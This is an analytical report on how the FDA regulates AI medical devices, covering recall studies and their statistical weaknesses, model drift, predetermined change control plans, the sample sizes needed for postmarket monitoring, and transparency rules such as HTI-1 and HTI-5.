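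Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates when they substantially change a model's training data or the conditions in which it is used. They also want companies to check whether similar patients get similar results, and regulators to ask for accuracy figures by demographic group. An update about new conditions would warn hospitals that accuracy might have changed, but measuring the change requires confirmed diagnoses, which are usually in hospital records rather than with the manufacturer. Finding these failures would therefore require hospitals to share outcomes for all the patients a program assessed, including those for whom nothing seemed to go wrong.

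## Using recalls to test whether weak validation matters

Recalls are rarer than adverse event reports but are firmer evidence of a problem, because a company has decided that something needs fixing. Researchers have therefore used recalls to test whether devices with little published validation do worse once on sale. Companies recall such devices more often, but it is much less clear that the lack of validation is the reason.

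### What counts as a recall

The FDA uses the term "recall" when a company corrects or removes a device because of a problem that violates the law. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, a correction takes place where the device is in use and can be a repair, a new setting or a new label, so hospitals can often keep using a recalled device. Many of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study probably never left the market, although the study refers to devices "formally withdrawn from the market".

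Companies start almost all recalls themselves. The FDA can order one but has rarely needed to. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a company has 10 working days to report a correction or removal it began because of a risk to health. If the problem is unlikely to harm anyone (class III), the company only has to keep a record, but it may still report the action. The action counts as a recall only if the FDA finds a violation. A conscientious company could therefore have more recalls than a careless one whose devices have the same faults.

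Whether there is a violation often depends on what the company claimed. The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of a blood test with a claimed sensitivity of 95%. Restoring the test to 95% after its real sensitivity falls to 90% is a recall, while raising it from 95% to 98% is an enhancement. By the same logic, a company could keep improving a mediocre AI program without recalling it, as long as the program met its original claims.

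### Devices, recalls and units

One fault can lead to several recall numbers, each covering one or more devices. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Atlan* (2024), an entry for an anesthesia machine, lists the recall number, the recall event ID and the 510(k) number in separate fields. If a fault affects three models with two clearances each, the FDA might record one event and three recall numbers. A researcher who counts every pairing of a recall number with a clearance would get six.

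The same entry shows that the manufacturer began the recall on 15 October 2024 and the FDA posted it on 13 November. The agency explains on the search page for its public *Medical Device Recalls* database that the posting date is when it classified the recall. An auditor should therefore use the date the company began the recall to calculate the time to recall. The auditor should also check the status field, because since 2017 the database may include actions that the FDA has not yet reviewed.

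Lee and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---:|
| Devices with at least one recall | 60 |
| Pairings of a recall number with a device | 182 |
| Individual units affected | At least 1.77 million |

The device is the best unit for testing whether validation matters, because a few products can dominate any other count, and repeated recalls of one product are not independent failures of testing. In the sample that Lin and colleagues studied, one device had 27 recalls, and five of the 40 recalled devices accounted for more than half of the total. The exact total is uncertain because the paper gives 113 recalls in the results and 111 in the discussion, and the rows of its table add up to 112.

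### Recalls among 950 devices

Lee and colleagues searched the recall database in November 2024 for all 950 devices then on the FDA's list. They sorted the devices by whether the public summaries reported no validation, a retrospective test or a prospective trial. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%). *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* reports almost the same rate for devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, with 197 of 3,194 recalled (6.2%). But many of the AI devices were newer, so problems had had less time to emerge.

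After adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds are the chance of a recall divided by the chance of no recall. If companies recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean they recalled about 10% of the others.

The lower end of the interval is well above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the paper does not state how many of the 950 devices had no reported validation, so readers can't calculate the recall rate in each group.

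Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) began within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference may be an artifact, because a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall. But Lee and colleagues also used a method that allows for unequal follow-up, and estimated that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The risk still seems highest early on, which is consistent both with faults that better testing would have caught and with the ordinary early problems of new equipment.

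At the end of the study, 108 of the recall events (59.3%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. The FDA's own database is a better source for repeating this count than the agency's downloadable data, which, according to openFDA's *Device Recall Overview*, do not show later changes in a recall's status.

In the paper, recalled devices with no reported validation had an average of 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those with a retrospective test. These averages include only devices that had a recall, so they don't show how likely a recall was. Yet they seem to be the basis for the claim in Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data* that devices without validation were "almost twice as likely to be recalled". The article also gives the dates of the search, 15 to 30 November 2024, as the dates of the recalls.

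Lee and colleagues write that 40% of recalled devices from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 77.7% from established public companies and 96.9% from smaller public ones. These are almost certainly percentages of recall events rather than devices, since 6 of 15, 80 of 103 and 62 of 64 produce those figures and the denominators add up to 182, the total number of recall events. If so, devices with no reported validation had 148 of the 182 events, or 81%. At an average of 3.4 recalls each, that is about 44 devices, or nearly three-quarters of the 60 recalled.

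Company type had a stronger association with recalls than validation did. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events, and their odds ratio for recall was 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products faster. They may also have more recalls because they sell more equipment and have more staff looking for faults.

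### A threefold gap that mostly disappears

Ren and colleagues used the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had already classified, 43 of which had a recall.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Companies recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 1.5 to 6.1, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But it does not independently confirm the earlier result, because both teams took their devices from the FDA's list only a few months apart.

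Ren and colleagues then built a statistical model with more than 30 characteristics of the devices and their reported problems. It produces hazard ratios, which compare how quickly companies recall different kinds of device. Devices with missing information about a clinical study had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Given the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

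The researchers still counted this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard ratio was above 1. That allows up to a one in five chance that missing information makes no difference or is associated with fewer recalls. A 95% interval entirely above 1 would require a probability of at least 97.5%.

A low threshold produces more false findings when so many characteristics are tested. In a conventional analysis of 30 irrelevant characteristics, about 12 would pass an 80% threshold in one direction or the other by chance. Ren and colleagues used a method that pulls weak effects toward zero, which should reduce that number. Even so, only two of the 11 characteristics they singled out had intervals that excluded 1: combining software with hardware, and having a European safety notice but no US adverse event report.

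The 11 do not include an explicit statement that there was no study. If a lack of testing leads to recalls, that is odd, because some devices with missing information have probably been tested. In the model, a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems had an estimated chance of recall within a year of 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information was missing. The threefold gap had shrunk to a difference of about a third between devices with and without a study, and the intervals around these estimates overlapped heavily.

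Device type probably explains part of the change, because recalls were far more common for devices with hardware (12.1%) than for standalone software (2.1%). Ren and colleagues do not report how many devices in each study group had hardware. If testing made no difference to recalls, and 45% of the devices without a study had hardware, compared with 15% of those with one, the recall rates would be 6.6% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.8. Device type alone would produce the whole threefold gap only if the shares were about 57% and 5%. An auditor may be able to check the actual shares, because the paper cites a public GitHub repository of device data.

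The adjusted figure could also be too low. If poor validation lets a faulty device onto the market, users may report problems before the company recalls it. Ren and colleagues included such reports in their model, so they may have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. The European notices are a separate problem because manufacturers issue them to announce corrective actions, so the same action could appear in the model both as a predictor of a recall and as the recall itself.

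### Recalls that have nothing to do with AI

Better clinical validation of an algorithm can't prevent a recall caused by a battery failure. The recall database has no category for AI errors, so researchers have had to rely on the causes that manufacturers report. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared these causes across three groups.

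| | AI devices | Software-related devices | All other 510(k) devices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalls | 162 | 9,639 | 43,100 |
| Software cause | 46% | 39% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Faulty material or component | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| Company still investigating | 23% | 6% | 9% |

Because of the last row, software could have caused from 46% to 69% of the AI device recalls, depending on what the companies find.

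The comparison with other software is partly circular. Chen and colleagues chose that group partly by searching for the word "software" in the stated cause and reason for each recall, so it was bound to include every recall with a software cause. Their method guaranteed that the group would have exactly as many of these recalls (3,715) as the much larger group of 510(k) devices, but they take the match as a sign that their search missed nothing. The search also left out hardware recalls of devices that contain software if their records don't mention it, which makes the 39% too high. The 9% is a sounder comparison, but it may show only that AI devices rely more on software than devices such as catheters do.

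Chen and colleagues also report that software design and device design together caused 91 of the AI recalls, or 50%. The correct number is 81, because the two causes account for 68 and 13 recalls, and 81 is half of the 162 AI recalls.

"Software design" can describe both a program that fails to start and a model that misses tumors. Lin and colleagues give more specific examples for their 40 recalled devices. They attribute the recalls of 11 devices to device failure alone, 20 to software alone, one to labeling alone and eight to a mixture. The device failures include grease that could cause false marks on head scans and badly made laboratory probes that gave false positive results. The software faults include a program that might bring up a different patient's scan for comparison and another that logged a blood glucose reading twice.

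Only one of the 40 examples, a recall for low sensitivity, fairly clearly involves the program's own accuracy. A few others, such as "incorrect measurements", might involve AI. Lin and colleagues give only short examples for devices with several recalls, so the recalls may include more AI errors than these examples show.

The same problem affects "diagnostic or measurement errors", the largest category in the study by Lee and colleagues, which accounts for 109 of the 182 events. A flipped image can lead to a wrong diagnosis even if no algorithm has misread it.

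### What would settle the question

If a device has no reported clinical study, a hospital can reasonably treat that as a warning sign and ask the company for more evidence. The hospital doesn't need to know why such devices have more recalls, but a regulator deciding whether to require more studies does. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or making clearances lapse if the company does not supply confirmatory data. There may be good reasons for both, but the association alone does not show that either would reduce recalls.

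The main difficulty is that company size, hardware and missing clinical studies may be correlated. A large company that sells a scanner with AI noise reduction may need only bench tests for clearance. The scanner also has moving parts that can break and, if it sells well, many users who can find faults. Such products could create an association between missing studies and recalls even if clinical testing prevented no recalls. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type and Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, but neither team adjusted for both, or for how many units were in use.

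How hard companies look for faults could also distort the results, as it does with adverse event reports. If the companies that look hardest also test more thoroughly before sale, their extra recalls would hide some of the benefit of testing.

*PROACTIVE-AI* (Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) provides some further, weak evidence that the manufacturer matters. It describes a classifier trained to tell 59 recalled devices from 1,243 others, and the company's name was among the three most influential inputs. The classifier's AUC was 0.961 on devices held back for testing. But the data on recalled and other devices came from differently structured files, and the researchers used a language model to fill in missing values, mostly for the recalled devices. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognize which file a device came from.

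A better study would compare similar products from the same company and account for how many of each are in use and how long each has been on the market. It would also need to separate recalls by cause. Clinical testing could not have prevented a broken lock or a weak battery, so if missing validation were associated as strongly with recalls for those faults as with recalls for wrong AI outputs, something other than clinical testing would have to explain the association. Researchers could start now by sorting recalls by the reasons manufacturers published, although many descriptions would be too vague to classify.

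There may still be too few AI-related recalls to test whether weak validation matters. If companies recalled 1% of well-validated devices for AI errors and 2% of the others, researchers would need about 2,300 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole FDA list has only 1,614 entries. Researchers could use far fewer devices if they measured each one's accuracy in hospitals, because every device would supply a result, even if it had never been recalled.

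## Checking how software changes and declining accuracy are monitored

An AI device can stop performing as it did in the company's test either because the manufacturer changes the software or because the patients, equipment or medical practice change while the software stays the same, which is known as drift. The FDA has a formal process for reviewing software changes but nothing comparable for drift in most devices. Adverse event reports rarely reveal drift because each extra error can look like the kind of error the company had already disclosed.

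### How a locked program becomes less accurate

Few AI devices, if any, learn from the patients they assess. Companies generally lock a program before sale and release any change as a new version, according to *AEGIS*, a paper that proposes a monitoring system for medical AI. In late 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorized any AI device that adapts in use, Healthcare Dive reported. A locked program gives the same result for the same scan every time, but its accuracy can still fall.

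One cause of declining accuracy is a change in the patients. Suppose a company tested a stroke program mostly on people with severe symptoms, and a hospital then starts scanning many people with mild ones. More of their blockages will be small and hard to see, so the program will miss a larger share, even though each kind of blockage looks the same as before.

The other cause is a change in the link between findings and disease. In 2019, hazy patches in both lungs on a CT scan had many possible causes. During the early waves of COVID-19, the same patches in a patient with a fever very often meant COVID-19. A program trained on older scans would have given wrong probabilities even for images that looked exactly like its training cases.

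If *x* is the program's input and *y* is whether the patient has the disease, the first kind of drift is a change in P(*x*) and the second is a change in P(*y* | *x*). When the patients change, a company can often add more cases of the new kind to its training data. If the link between input and disease changes, the old cases no longer reflect it, so the company may have to drop or relabel them. A pandemic brings both changes at once, and a hospital may not be able to tell them apart. A new scanner can also reduce accuracy by changing how the images look.

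### What a change control plan must contain

The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, federal law has explicitly provided an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The company describes future changes in the plan, and the FDA authorizes them in advance.

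The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency first finalized it in December 2024, and the current version is dated August 2025. A separate draft, the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, covers devices of every kind, so an auditor should check which document a company cites. The AI guidance is not binding, but if a company does not fix the problems reviewers find in its plan, the FDA may authorize the device only after the company withdraws the plan.

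In the December 2024 text, the FDA sets out a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The company lists a small number of specific changes. It states whether people or software will make each one, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come.
2. For each change, the company writes a protocol covering the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update to users.
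3. The company assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and cites the plan's version number in the authorization letter.
5. When the company makes a listed change, it tests the new version against both the original device and the latest version, and keeps the results in its own records.
6. If the new version misses a pass mark and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change.

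A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, support for other scanner models, or better performance in a particular group of patients. The changes must stay within the device's intended use and, in general, within the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorized it. Aidoc probably could not have used a plan to lower the minimum size of aneurysm its program looks for, because that changed what the device was for. If a company makes a listed change without following the plan's protocol, the company will probably need a new submission. The FDA would also generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

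Testing against the original device keeps small losses from adding up over several updates, as they can along a chain of predicates. The law similarly requires a company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan.

One device updated in this way is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one in subgroups.

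These checks apply when a company changes the software, so they would not reveal that a locked program had become less accurate at one hospital. The FDA does expect companies with a plan to monitor safety and performance as they make changes, and it suggests observed drift as one possible trigger for retraining. But in its guidance, the FDA says only that a company's surveillance procedures "may include real-world monitoring", and it sets no minimum number of cases or hospitals.

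### How many devices have a plan, and what the public can see

The latest count across all specialties comes from Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers radiology alone up to April 2026, lists 34 AI devices with a plan, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

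*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a third, much higher figure, reporting plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). This conflicts with the other two counts, because if 22 of the 43 plans date from 2025, at most 21 can date from 2023 and 2024 combined. The study relied on the wording of summaries, so it may have counted devices whose summaries mention a plan even though the FDA had not authorized one for them. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's public database disagreed with the summary and the researchers had to decide which was right, so an auditor should check both.

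The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the pass marks and how the company will inform users. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements of each plan: a list of changes, a test protocol, a notification plan and an impact assessment. They found a list of changes for 90% of the plans and all four elements for 72%. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions and 30% on direct messages to customers. A hospital that doesn't reread the manual after an update could easily miss a change in performance.

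The radiology study looked for more detail and had less encouraging results. The public descriptions averaged five on an eight-point scale, and some scored zero. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. Companies may have put both in their confidential plans, but a hospital can't tell from the public record whether they have promised to watch for a decline in performance.

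The results of an update are harder still to find. Because a change made under a plan needs no new submission, it produces no new clearance summary and no new row in the FDA's list. The auditor can read what the company intended to do but not how the new version performed. The best place to look is the labeling, where the FDA recommends that companies add a summary of current performance and a description of the changes made. Hospitals should record the software version with each result so they can compare accuracy before and after an update.

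### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

To find out whether sensitivity has fallen, a hospital needs enough patients who really have the disease. A standard formula for the number is

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ is the new one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual error rates, which are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and a 20% chance of missing a real decline. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the top of the fraction is (0.588 + 0.336)², or about 0.85, and the bottom is 0.01. The hospital therefore needs about 85 confirmed positive cases.

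| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed positive cases | Scans at 8% prevalence | Scans at 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% to 80% | 85 | 1,100 | 8,500 |
| 90% to 85% | 315 | 3,900 | 31,500 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,850 | 23,000 | 185,000 |

A hospital that runs the program on 20 scans a day would need about 14 months to reach 8,500. By then the program would have missed about 17 patients instead of eight or nine. Getting the same assurance about a group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients would take more than 11 years.

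Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on knowing the old sensitivity exactly and checking only once, at the end. The old sensitivity usually comes from a test with a few hundred positive cases at most. A hospital that tested each month's cases separately, with a 5% false alarm rate each time, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would reduce that chance, but the hospital would then need more cases to detect a real decline.

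The hardest requirement is knowing the true diagnosis of every patient with the disease, including those the program missed. Staff naturally follow up the scans that the program flags, but the missed cases are among the scans it doesn't flag. Suppose a program with 90% specificity assesses 10,000 scans, 100 of which show the disease. At 80% sensitivity, it leaves about 8,930 scans unflagged, including 20 missed cases. If the hospital carefully rechecked a random 1,000 of the unflagged scans, it would expect to find about two missed cases, compared with about one if sensitivity were 90%, so a sample of that size is too small to distinguish between the two sensitivities.

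For some diseases, it also takes a long time to find out what a program missed. A missed stroke will often become obvious within days, but in the MASAI trial it took up to two years to count the breast cancers that screening had missed. If a program's accuracy began to decline today, a similar check would not be complete until late 2028.

### Proxy measures and how they mislead

Because confirmed diagnoses are scarce, a hospital may instead track a proxy, the simplest being how often the program raises an alert. The table shows this alert rate for the same 10,000 scans, again with 90% specificity.

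| | Before | Sensitivity falls to 80% | Disease becomes twice as common |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 80 | 180 |
| False alerts | 990 | 990 | 980 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts per 100 scans | 10.8 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8.3% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The alert rate barely changes when the program starts missing twice as many patients, but it rises noticeably when the disease becomes more common and the program's accuracy stays the same. Someone watching this rate would investigate a harmless change and overlook the additional missed patients. The share of correct alerts has the same weakness, since it is highest in the column where the disease is more common, even though the program has not improved. Even a complete count of missed cases would not be enough without the number of patients who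 had the disease, because that count is 20 in both of the last two columns.

A second proxy is agreement between the program and the radiologist. It is easy to measure because the hospital already has the radiologist's report, and a sudden drop is a good reason to investigate. But a tumor that both miss is recorded as a correct negative, and if radiologists see the program's output before they write the report, some will follow its mistakes, so agreement will stay high as accuracy falls.

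The FDA made a related argument in April 2026, when it refused a petition from Harrison.ai, the maker of Annalise Enterprise, to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The company had argued that radiologists readily detect changes that could affect a device's safety or effectiveness. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that a wrong output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the true state of the disease. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

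Hospitals can also monitor the inputs, such as patients' ages, scanner settings or image brightness. This doesn't require diagnoses and can give early warning of a change in patients or equipment, but it can't show whether the change affects accuracy. It also misses changes in how findings relate to disease, because the images may look the same as before.

### What hospitals, registries and the FDA do now

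The public record contains little sign of routine monitoring. A 2024 review of 692 cleared AI devices found that 9.0% of the FDA's public documents mentioned a prospective study for postmarket surveillance. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. It also understates what companies do, because a clearance summary dates from before the device went on sale, but it does show that companies seldom described such a study in advance.

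Surveys of hospitals give a somewhat better picture. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used 2023 survey data and found that, among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Many of those models came with the hospital's electronic records system and were not FDA-authorized devices. A hospital could also answer yes after one check at installation, which would not detect later drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies relevant to US hospitals and concluded that continuous surveillance was underused and that hospitals' capacity to govern AI was uneven.

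Imaging registries can help with the shortage of cases by combining data from many sites. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which compares the outputs of imaging programs with radiologists' reports. This helps identify sites where agreement is unusually low. But the report is a proxy for the diagnosis, and hospitals that choose to join a registry are probably more careful than average.

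The FDA has acknowledged the problem but has not yet settled on a solution. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI device software discusses plans for detecting data drift after release. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure how AI devices perform in real-world use, including which data to use and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no duties on companies or hospitals. When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition six months later, it still cited the limitations of postmarket monitoring as a reason to keep review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

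### Who should be responsible for monitoring

Manufacturers are well placed to monitor their own software because they know how it works, can see patterns across customers, and are the only ones who can fix it. Harrison.ai used a version of this argument in its petition, which would have let companies judge a device's risk and choose a matching postmarket plan instead of filing a 510(k) submission. The FDA objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate those plans. It also pointed out that, over several years, it had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared for one type of detection software, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the companies that filed those submissions already had a similar authorized device.

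That supports keeping review before sale, but it doesn't show who should monitor devices afterwards. Manufacturers often lack the data to do so, which is the more direct objection to relying on them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), commenting on the petition, noted that vendors have "variable access to real-world patient data". A company may know that its program flagged a scan but never learn what the biopsy showed. It also has little incentive to look for a decline in accuracy that could lead to a recall.

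Hospitals have the biopsy results, and they are the first to know when they buy a new scanner or start treating different patients. But a small hospital might wait years for 85 positive cases, and it may have no statistician to analyze them. Pooling data across hospitals solves this only if accuracy declines at many of them. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% at one of ten equally large hospitals, the pooled figure would fall to 89%, and it would take about 7,250 positive cases to detect the difference. Pooled reports therefore have to show results for each hospital as well as the total, and some hospitals will still have too few cases to judge.

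The FDA could require companies to monitor their devices and to use the same methods. The law already allows it to require a PCCP to include performance requirements for changes and notification if the device does not work as intended. The radiology study recommends that the agency authorize a plan only if the company reports its monitoring measures and triggers in a standardized way. This would cover few devices, since only about one in 20 recent AI devices has a plan. If the FDA required monitoring only from companies with plans, others would have one more reason not to submit one, even though their devices can drift just as much. The agency also has no patient records of its own, so any requirement would depend on data from hospitals.

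In the most workable arrangement, hospitals would supply confirmed diagnoses, including those for a sample of patients the program did not flag. Manufacturers would pay for the analysis and publish accuracy by version and site, and the FDA would set the minimum sample and how large a decline requires action. This would take hospital staff time and raise privacy questions, so it makes sense to start with programs whose errors are both dangerous and hard for a clinician to notice. Regular spot checks would probably be enough for a program whose measurements a technician can quickly repeat by hand.

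## Whether transparency requirements changed what companies disclose

Since 2021 the FDA has repeatedly encouraged companies to disclose more about how they build and test AI devices. Clearance summaries have improved in some respects, most clearly in reporting results for different groups of patients. But nearly everything the FDA issued was advice, and studies comparing summaries over time can't show that the advice caused the improvement.

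### Binding rules and advice

The main binding disclosure rules for AI devices are Section 807.92, which covers clearance summaries, and the special controls for each device type. The table shows what US agencies have added since 2021.

| Date | Document | Who must follow it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Good Machine Learning Practice principles | No one | Ten principles for developing AI devices, one of them on information for users |
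| January 2024 | HTI-1 rule | Developers of certified health record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool |
| June 2024 | Transparency principles | No one | Who needs information about a device, what they need and when |
| January 2025 | Draft guidance on AI device software | No one | Recommended contents of submissions and labeling, with a sample model card |
| October 2026 | HTI-5 rule | Developers of certified health record software | Withdrawal of the 31 facts |

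The FDA wrote the ten 2021 principles with the Canadian and British device regulators. One is that companies should give users clear information, including the device's intended use, its accuracy in relevant subgroups, and the data behind it. An international forum of regulators adopted a harmonized version in 2025, according to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*. The principles set no format, deadline or penalty, so a company can agree with all of them and still publish very little.

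The same three regulators issued the 2024 principles, which deal only with transparency. They define it as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the people who need it, but the definition doesn't specify which information is appropriate. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* acknowledges that FDA summaries may lack information some readers need, and says that determining exactly what they need is an unsolved problem.

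The January 2025 draft guidance is more specific. It includes a sample model card, a short standard description of how a company built and tested a model and what the model is for. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) points out that the FDA calls transparency and explainability "important factors" in the draft but does not make them mandatory. By contrast, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires instructions for use that cover accuracy, known risks and performance in specific groups of patients.

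Hekler and Buettner still described the FDA's device guidance as a draft in May 2026, and readers can check its current status on the agency's website. It is easy to confuse with the FDA's guidance on AI in drug development, which also dates from January 2025 and was still a draft in September 2026, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. Even a final version of the device guidance would not be binding. But FDA reviewers can ask for missing information while they decide on a submission, so some companies probably treat the agency's advice as a requirement.

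### The rule for health record software

The strictest US transparency rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) rather than the FDA. ONC runs the certification program for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). HTI-1 required developers that supplied a predictive tool with their certified software, such as a sepsis alert, to give users a set of facts about the tool called source attributes.

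ONC first proposed 14 attributes but settled on 31, in nine categories, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*. The attributes include who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training data, its measured performance and the schedule for rechecking it. Developers had to provide them in plain language by 31 December 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to analyze and reduce each tool's risks.

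Many of these tools have no clearance summary because they fall outside the FDA's device review. Hekler and Buettner cite the sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of health records. Hospitals could use it without FDA review, and it performed poorly outside the setting where Epic developed it and produced too many alerts. For tools like this, the source attributes gave hospitals information they might otherwise have had to negotiate for.

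But HTI-1 made the attributes available only to users of the software, so outside researchers could not audit them as they audit FDA summaries. ONC also dropped a proposal that would have required software to show clearly when another company had not supplied its attributes, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

In its December 2024 fact sheet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, ONC urged clinicians to tell hospital leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" About a year later, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the requirement, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its fact sheet on the HTI-5 proposal.

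ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed 14, but it did not scale back the proposed AI changes. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that certification will no longer require developers to display and update source attributes for AI tools or manage the tools' risks. The estimated $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the AI provisions cost.

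Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons for the removal. The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the main readers had always been the hospital committees that choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians.

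The commenters make a good point, because a hospital can benefit from a document even if only three of its employees read it. ONC's argument about the FDA is also weak for tools the FDA does not review. The argument about cost is harder to judge without knowing whether committees made better decisions because they had the cards.

### What studies of FDA summaries found

Three studies have looked for changes in what companies disclose about FDA-authorized devices. Lin and colleagues compared devices from before 2021 with those from 2021 to July 2023.

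| Reported or available | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 and later (254 devices) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bias assessment, meaning results by patient group | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Testing or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Whether data were retrospective or prospective | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| Related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

All five differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Bias assessments became substantially more common, although four in five of the later summaries still had none. Across both periods, only 17 of the 691 summaries gave results by race or ethnicity. Lin and colleagues found no change in the share of studies that were prospective, so companies said more about their testing, but it isn't clear that the tests became more demanding.

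Both declines may have ordinary explanations. A device from 2023 had less time to appear in a journal than one from 2015. The safety assessments often covered matters such as electrical safety and reactions to materials that touch the skin, which do not apply to a standalone program that only reads scans. If such programs made up more of the later devices, the share with safety results would fall even if no company became less open.

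That shift would have to be large to explain the whole decline. If 90% of devices with hardware and 3% of standalone programs reported safety results in both periods, the share of devices with hardware would have to drop from about 39% to 12%. Imaging equipment alone still makes up about a quarter of the FDA's current list, so the change in the mix of devices probably explains only part of the decline.

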